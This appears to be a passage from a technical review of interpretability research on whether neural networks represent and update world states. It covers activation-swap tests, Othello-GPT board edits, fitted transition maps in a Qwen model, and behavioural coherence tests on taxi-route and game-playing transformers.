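Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from normal activations distinguishes genuinely successful swaps from those that succeed only because of a hidden pathway. They planted such pathways in four language models, so they could tell which swaps depended on them, and designed the pathways to stay silent on every test prompt. They then scored each detector by how often it ranked a swap that depended on a planted pathway as more suspicious than a genuine success. On a task about "he" and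 "she", the distance from the swapped activation to the nearest normal one scored between 21% and 46%, while guessing gives 50%, so the swaps that depended on a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to normal activations than the genuine successes were.

Liu and Chen got better results by testing further downstream. They reran each swap while holding every later unit within its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the network's preference disappeared. This test scored 82% to 100% when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their range. When each unit stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 39% and 70% on the three larger models. A refinement that also covered combinations helped in some cases but scored only 48% on one model's pronoun task.

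When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task with the more visible kind of planted pathway present, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. This does not show how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps relied on individual later units leaving their range. In an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 30% of successes on a verb-agreement task relied on this, but only after Liu and Chen had barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

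A range check on a claimed world state would detect a swap that gives the robot's encoding a value no program ever produces. It would miss the linear map that turned "the man" into "the women", because that swap produces an ordinary state that is wrong only for the input the researcher started with.

### Following the signal and changing the task

Exposing a parasite feature requires checking whether the network itself connects the two directions. For the gender hypothesis, replacing the entire state for "the man" with the one for "the woman" answers this question. A competent model continues both sentences with "is", so the full swap leaves the verb singular, while the learned swap makes it plural. The same comparison reveals little about the carry in Llama, because a full swap at the end of the prompt would tend to transfer the source's whole answer whether or not a carry exists.

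Researchers can also trace which components write to a direction and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues did this for their direction in the residual stream. The heads known to signal name order write to it, and its cosine similarity with the direction to which the later heads are most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. Sutter and colleagues instead moved activations around the two-dimensional plane that their map had found and recorded the output at each point. For genuine number agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the parasitic variables, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other.

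A parasitic world state could arise in a network that counts the instructions in a program and has a separate direction that makes it predict a collision. If a map combined the two, a researcher could swap in activations from a longer program and make the network predict "collision", as if the robot had reached a wall. In ordinary runs, though, adding instructions that turn the robot on the spot would raise the count without making the network predict a collision.

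Another check is to run further instructions after the swap. If the discriminating direction is inert, like the added gender neuron, the swapped value cannot reach the next step, and decoding with the map there will give the base run's next state. If the network carries the count forward for some other purpose, decoding may still give the swapped-in value. The researcher must then also check that later predictions follow this value without a new edit at every step.

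The map should also work, without retraining, on questions it was not fitted to. If a variable represents the subject's gender, the swap that changes the verb should also change "he" to "she" later in the sentence, which swapping the inert neuron could never do. For the robot, swaps made with a map fitted to collision predictions should also change the answer to "Which column is the robot in?". A failure is harder to interpret, because a network may keep separate copies of a state for separate tasks. Adding a landmark to the task can also remove the symmetries of an empty grid, since a map that is off by a quarter turn will put the landmark in the wrong place.

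## Tests on networks said to track a changing world

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The standard example of a learned world model comes from Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. Its input never included the board, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. In the best layer, a two-layer probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares.

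To test whether the network used the board state that the probe decoded, Li and colleagues changed one disc at a time. They adjusted the activations for the latest move until the probe's output matched the new colour, repeated this in the later layers, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per board, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes a simpler encoding. The network represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, and a linear probe can decode this with up to 99.6% accuracy. Adding one vector per layer was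 enough to change a disc's colour in this encoding, and the predictions then averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

These experiments support the decoding claim and the use claim, but they don't test the update claim. The definitions in a later study, *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), help show why. It describes an Othello-like game by its starting board, a rule for which moves are legal, and an update rule for what a move does to the board. Its variant NoMidFlip has the same starting board and legality rule as Othello, but a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. If a move traps three discs, Othello flips all three and NoMidFlip leaves the middle one alone. Any given board has the same legal moves in both games, so a researcher who edits a board and then checks the legal moves will expect the same answer whichever update rule the network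 follows.

When Chawla and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of games, probes fitted to one game could be used to edit the boards of another nearly as well as probes fitted to that other game. They also found a signal in the middle layers for which game is being played. Steering it changed which rules the network applied to an opening that is legal in both games. This comes closer to intervening on the update, but it switches the whole rule system and doesn't test any single transition. A direct test would edit the board, feed in another move and examine the resulting board, although in a transformer the earlier, unedited moves can interfere.

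Other work on Othello-GPT has examined parts of the board update. Nanda and colleagues found directions that mark which discs the latest move flipped, or the difference between the old board and the new one. Removing the mark from a flipped disc changed the predicted moves roughly as it should, with 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit. They warn against concluding that the network adds up these differences move by move, because a transformer has no recurrent loop in which to do so. Late in the game, the network often arrives at the legal moves before the layer where the full board becomes readable, so it probably has ways of finding them that don't rely on the full board.

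*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier research that traced part of the disc flipping to a neuron in an early layer. When a move traps discs, the neuron fires and changes the network's representation of the board accordingly. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to summarise what individual neurons respond to; the neurons for the trapping rule are mostly in layers 5 and 6. This evidence about mechanism is more relevant to the update than any board edit, but it covers one rule at a time.

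Cao and colleagues fed the network games that contained an illegal move and measured the distance between its activations at successive moves. Compared with ordinary games, these distances tended to be shorter after the illegal move than before it. A score based on this difference ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It did better on moves that trapped nothing (76%) than on moves to an occupied square (60%). So the activations reflect whether a move is legal, but weakly by this measure, and the experiment included no intervention.

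### A fitted map for each action

Yang's study of Qwen3-4B, the language model that read about containers being emptied or filled with a colour, did test the transition. For each of five actions, Yang took the activation x at the end of the prompt before the action and the activation x′ after it. Yang then fitted an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift,

Aₐ(x) = Wₐx + bₐ,

so that its result came as close as possible to x′. The error is the distance that remains, divided by the distance that the activation really moved:

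‖Aₐ(x) − x′‖ / ‖x′ − x‖.

A perfect map scores 0, and a map that leaves x unchanged scores 1. Yang set a pass mark of 0.50 beforehand, fitted the maps on four containers, used a fifth to choose settings, and tested on two others.

The remaining tests use the maps in succession. To test composition, Yang applied one action's map, then another's, and compared the result with the network's own activation after both actions. For inverses, applying an action's map and then the map of the action that undoes it should return x. The maps have closure if they produce the network's own activations for unseen starting states, and still do so when applied repeatedly.

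Unlike the homomorphism equation, closure requires a simple map to reproduce the update. Suppose a network represents the four states of a counter as the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. The map x + 1 gets three of the steps right but sends 3 to 4 instead of back to 0, and no affine map gets all four right. If the states sit at successive corners of a square, a quarter turn gets all four steps right. A decoder can read the counter equally well in both cases, and the network may advance it correctly in both. A failed test therefore rules out a simple rule in the chosen coordinates, but leaves open whether the network makes the right transition in a more complicated way.

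To check that the tests can be passed, Yang built a system in which the right maps exist. Its states are the 120 orderings of five objects (the permutation group S₅), and each of its ten actions swaps two objects. Yang wrote each ordering as a matrix of zeros and ones, added seven numbers that the actions never change, and rotated the result into a 64-dimensional space. Maps fitted on 80 orderings passed every test, including those for composition and inverses, on the other 40, with errors below one part in ten million.

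Yang then distorted this system to check the test's sensitivity. Rotating the coordinates for the held-out orderings alone raised the median one-step error to 0.81 at the strongest setting, even though a decoder still recovered every state. Bending the whole space smoothly raised it to only 0.012. Of the 30 strongest cases, 23 failed at least one closure test, one fewer than Yang had required in advance. Passing the test therefore does not rule out some curvature, and failing it may mean only that unseen containers use different coordinates from the ones in the fit.

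At layer 28 of Qwen3-4B, a probe identified the container's state with 83% accuracy, against 21% for a control with random labels. The mean one-step error on unseen containers was 0.519, just short of the pass mark. A constant shift alone gave an error of 0.917, so the maps capture much of what an action does. After seeing the results, Yang refitted the maps with the fifth container's data included, which reduced the error to 0.474. This later fit cannot count as new confirmation, but it shows that whether the maps pass the one-step test depends on how they are fitted.

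Refitting the one-step maps barely improved their accuracy when composed. The original maps had a two-step error of 0.811, and the best refit reached 0.787. A single map fitted directly to pairs of actions had an error of 0.443, so a reasonably accurate affine map for two actions exists, but chaining the one-step maps doesn't produce it. Applying only the map for the last action gave an error of 0.685, lower than applying both.

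That last figure shows a weakness of the task. Filling a container with blue makes its earlier colour irrelevant, so the final state depends only on the final action, and a model can answer without carrying any state forward. For all ten pairs of actions, applying the maps in the right order came closer to the true activation than applying them in the wrong order, but this does not show that the maps compose, because the right order still missed by 0.811.

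Yang compared four layers. In the intervention, Yang replaced activations with those for another state and measured how far the answer shifted towards that state, in logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities):

| Layer | One-step error | Two-step error | Effect of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.299 | 0.542 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.347 | 0.726 | 0.00 |
| 28 | 0.519 | 0.811 | 2.33 |
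| 36 | 0.549 | not tested | 4.41 |

The maps fit best where replacing the activation has no measurable effect on the answer, and worst where replacing it has the largest effect, so testing only one layer would have been misleading. The good fit at layer 4 might come from the wording of the prompts rather than from a tracked state. When the last colour mentioned was not the container's current colour, a probe at that layer found the right state only about a quarter of the time, slightly above its control. Inserting 64 tokens of neutral text before the question also raised the one-step error there from 0.299 to 0.434. Yang regards the matter as unresolved.

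Yang did not run the inverse test on Qwen, because the prompts designed for it had their intended effect in only 49% of cases and Yang required 80%. Yang did run it on smaller transformers trained from scratch on the orderings of five objects. The transformers in all six of the larger runs learned the task well enough to qualify for the closure tests, but none passed. On held-out orderings, the one-step error was about 1, roughly the same as always guessing the average activation.

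A follow-up analysis of this failure found an error of 0.26 on orderings used in the fit and 0.79 on those held out. In the constructed system, the 120 matrices span only 17 dimensions, so 80 examples determine what an action must do to the other 40. If a trained network gave each ordering its own independent direction, an exact affine map would still exist for every action, but 80 examples could not reveal what it does to the rest. The held-out test would then fail even if every transition were correct, because the orderings would share no structure in the activations. Such a network would resemble a lookup table, and excluding lookup tables is a good reason to hold states out. But the result reflects how regular the representation is more than whether the next state is right.

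The study is a preprint by a single author. It covers one pretrained model, four layers, the last token of the prompt and mainly affine maps, and its three datasets come from the same trained weights. The study could have missed an update that works through attention to earlier tokens or through a nonlinear map.

### Right states without steps

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* shows what one such update looks like. Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models, mostly a small Pythia model, to read a sequence of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and give the order of the objects after each one. That order depends on all the rearrangements so far, not just the last one.

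A network could compute each order from the one before, using one layer per action. It can use fewer layers because rearrangements are associative. Applying a, b, c and d in turn gives the same result as combining a with b, combining c with d, and then combining the two results. The network can therefore combine neighbouring actions into pairs in the first layer, blocks of four in the second and blocks of eight in the third, so eight actions take three layers and a hundred take seven.

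The network then computes the order after eight actions from the order after four and the combined effect of actions five to eight. A probe can read the order after seven actions at the seventh position, but overwriting it would leave the eighth answer unchanged. So every state can be right even though none causes the next, as with the transformers that recounted their items from the input.

Li, Guo and Andreas tested which method the networks used by taking pairs of sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement and copying the activations for the first few positions, at one layer, from one run into the other. If this restores the original final answer, the information about the first rearrangement is still confined to those positions at that layer. With step-by-step computation, the information should advance by one position per layer. In the trained networks, the distance it travelled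 instead grew exponentially with depth, as expected from the associative method. The length of the sequences whose final order probes could read also grew exponentially. They found no sign of step-by-step computation in any of the models, though they point out that matching the patterns expected from an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses it.

Some networks used a variant of the associative method that relies on parity. Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of two-object swaps, and a whole sequence is odd if it contains an odd number of odd rearrangements. These networks computed the sequence's parity in their early layers, which rules out half of the possible orders, and used the associative method to identify the correct order among the rest. They usually performed less well on sequences longer than those in training. Sometimes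 the order of the training examples alone determined which version a network learned, so a result for one trained network need not hold for another that differs only in that order.

The experiments test whether a state is causally used and how it comes about. They show that the homomorphism equation fails if one takes the latest position as the network's state. The network still captures the environment's dynamics in another form, since the code for two adjacent blocks together is the composition of the codes for each. But each block stores a map from starting states to final states, which can be much larger than a state. Five objects have 120 orders and only 120 possible block effects, whereas an environment with n states can have up to nⁿ block effects. For a robot that walls may stop, the effect of ten instructions depends on where it starts, so the shortcut could require storing far more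 information there than it does for permutations.

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, measured a condition of this kind in small transformers trained to carry out commands such as "jump twice" and "look then walk". They fitted an operator to predict the activations for a phrase from those for its parts, and called its prediction error the homomorphism error. As they added meaningless words to the training commands, the error for phrases such as "jump twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on longer, unfamiliar commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to these results accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Penalising the error during training improved accuracy, which is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation is.

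However, the measure is flawed because An and Du define the activation for a whole phrase as the average of the vectors for its two parts, instead of taking it from a later point where the network has processed the phrase. In the version used for training, the operator receives both vectors and only has to average them, which it could do for any network. The experiment also uses phrases and has no world in which actions change the state. It suggests that regular activations help a network to generalise, but it doesn't measure whether one state leads to the right next state.

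Engineers can also build the stepwise update into a network. In *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026), Lee designed a recurrent network that transforms its state with every action, then projects the result back onto a set of valid states. The task combines two independent sets of three objects. Training sequences had eight actions and never contained certain pairs of consecutive actions. Test sequences required those pairs, so memorising which actions follow which would not be enough. The network got the final state right in all 250 trials at each length, up to 1,048,576 actions. Standard recurrent networks trained in the same way scored near the floor. Lee also measured the homomorphism error directly and found it low. Accuracy collapsed when Lee replaced the hard projection with a softer one, as one would expect if the hard projection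 stops small errors from accumulating. These results show that a network built for the purpose can satisfy the transition test over very long runs.

An explicit transition module does not guarantee that a network implements its environment's dynamics. In the simulated control tasks of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, systems trained on images encoded positions accurately but velocities much less accurately. A still image of a pole looks the same whether the pole is swinging left or right, but the next image will differ. If a latent state merges the two cases, no transition module can update it correctly for both. Supplying the true velocities to TD-MPC2 on the cart-and-pole task raised the agreement between its predictions and the encoded observations after ten steps from 30% to 81%, but barely changed its reward. The same addition did not help DreamerV3, so missing velocities are only part of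 the explanation.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A network's behaviour can also show whether its states are consistent, without anyone examining its internals. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. They used shortest routes for some networks, shortest routes through simulated traffic for others, and random walks for the rest.

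Two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. Vafa and colleagues tested this by sampling 30 continuations that the network accepted after one route and checking every turn of each after the other route. They also took pairs of different states and checked how many of the continuations that are possible from only one of them the network could identify. The results, next to two older measures, were:

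| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds intersection | Same state, same continuations | Different states told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

All three networks would score close to a perfect map on the older measures. The probe tests decoding, and the legal-turn test checks only one turn ahead, which is rarely enough to tell two places apart. For the random-walk network, agreement between routes to the same state is 100% for single turns but 50% for full continuations.

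The agreement test is so strict that rare errors could produce that 50%. One rejected turn anywhere in the 30 continuations counts as a failure. If each has 40 turns, there are 1,200 chances to fail, and a network that made independent errors on about one turn in 1,700 would score only 50%. But Vafa and colleagues have evidence that the errors are not random. They reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes and got streets that point in impossible directions or pass over others. When they corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

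Because of this incoherence, the network trained on shortest routes handled detours badly. It normally produced a valid route 99% of the time, but only 6% of the time when the experimenters replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. The random-walk network still completed 74% of its routes when they replaced three quarters of its turns with random legal ones. Shortest routes rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, so a network trained only on them has few examples to learn it from.

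This is relevant to the taxi network that Beckmann and colleagues studied, which also learned from random routes. Its mostly correct results on the street test are consistent with a map that is wrong in particular places. Behavioural tests alone could not have located those errors in the activations, and the activation tests could not have shown how much the errors disrupt a long journey.

The behavioural test supplies some of the evidence about Othello that editing boards could not. Vafa and colleagues applied it to the original Othello-GPT and to a related network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained on championship games. Othello-GPT treated openings that lead to the same board alike in 98% of cases, whereas the championship network almost never did. When a tenth of the moves were replaced by random legal ones, Othello-GPT still finished 97% of games without an illegal move, and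 the championship network only 5%. A network that updates the board correctly must treat different histories of the same board alike, but because the test measures only outputs, a network could also pass by recomputing the board from the whole list of moves each time.

The follow-up *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gives a trained network a small amount of new data and examines how it extrapolates. If the network represents the board in the relevant sense, it should treat positions with the same board alike. Othello networks instead tended to group positions by their set of legal next moves. That grouping has no dynamics of its own, because two boards can allow the same moves now and different ones after the same next move. Editing experiments still show that Othello-GPT represents individual discs and uses them, but this finding suggests that when such a network learns something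 new, it may rely on what it needed for predicting the next move and not use the rest of the board.
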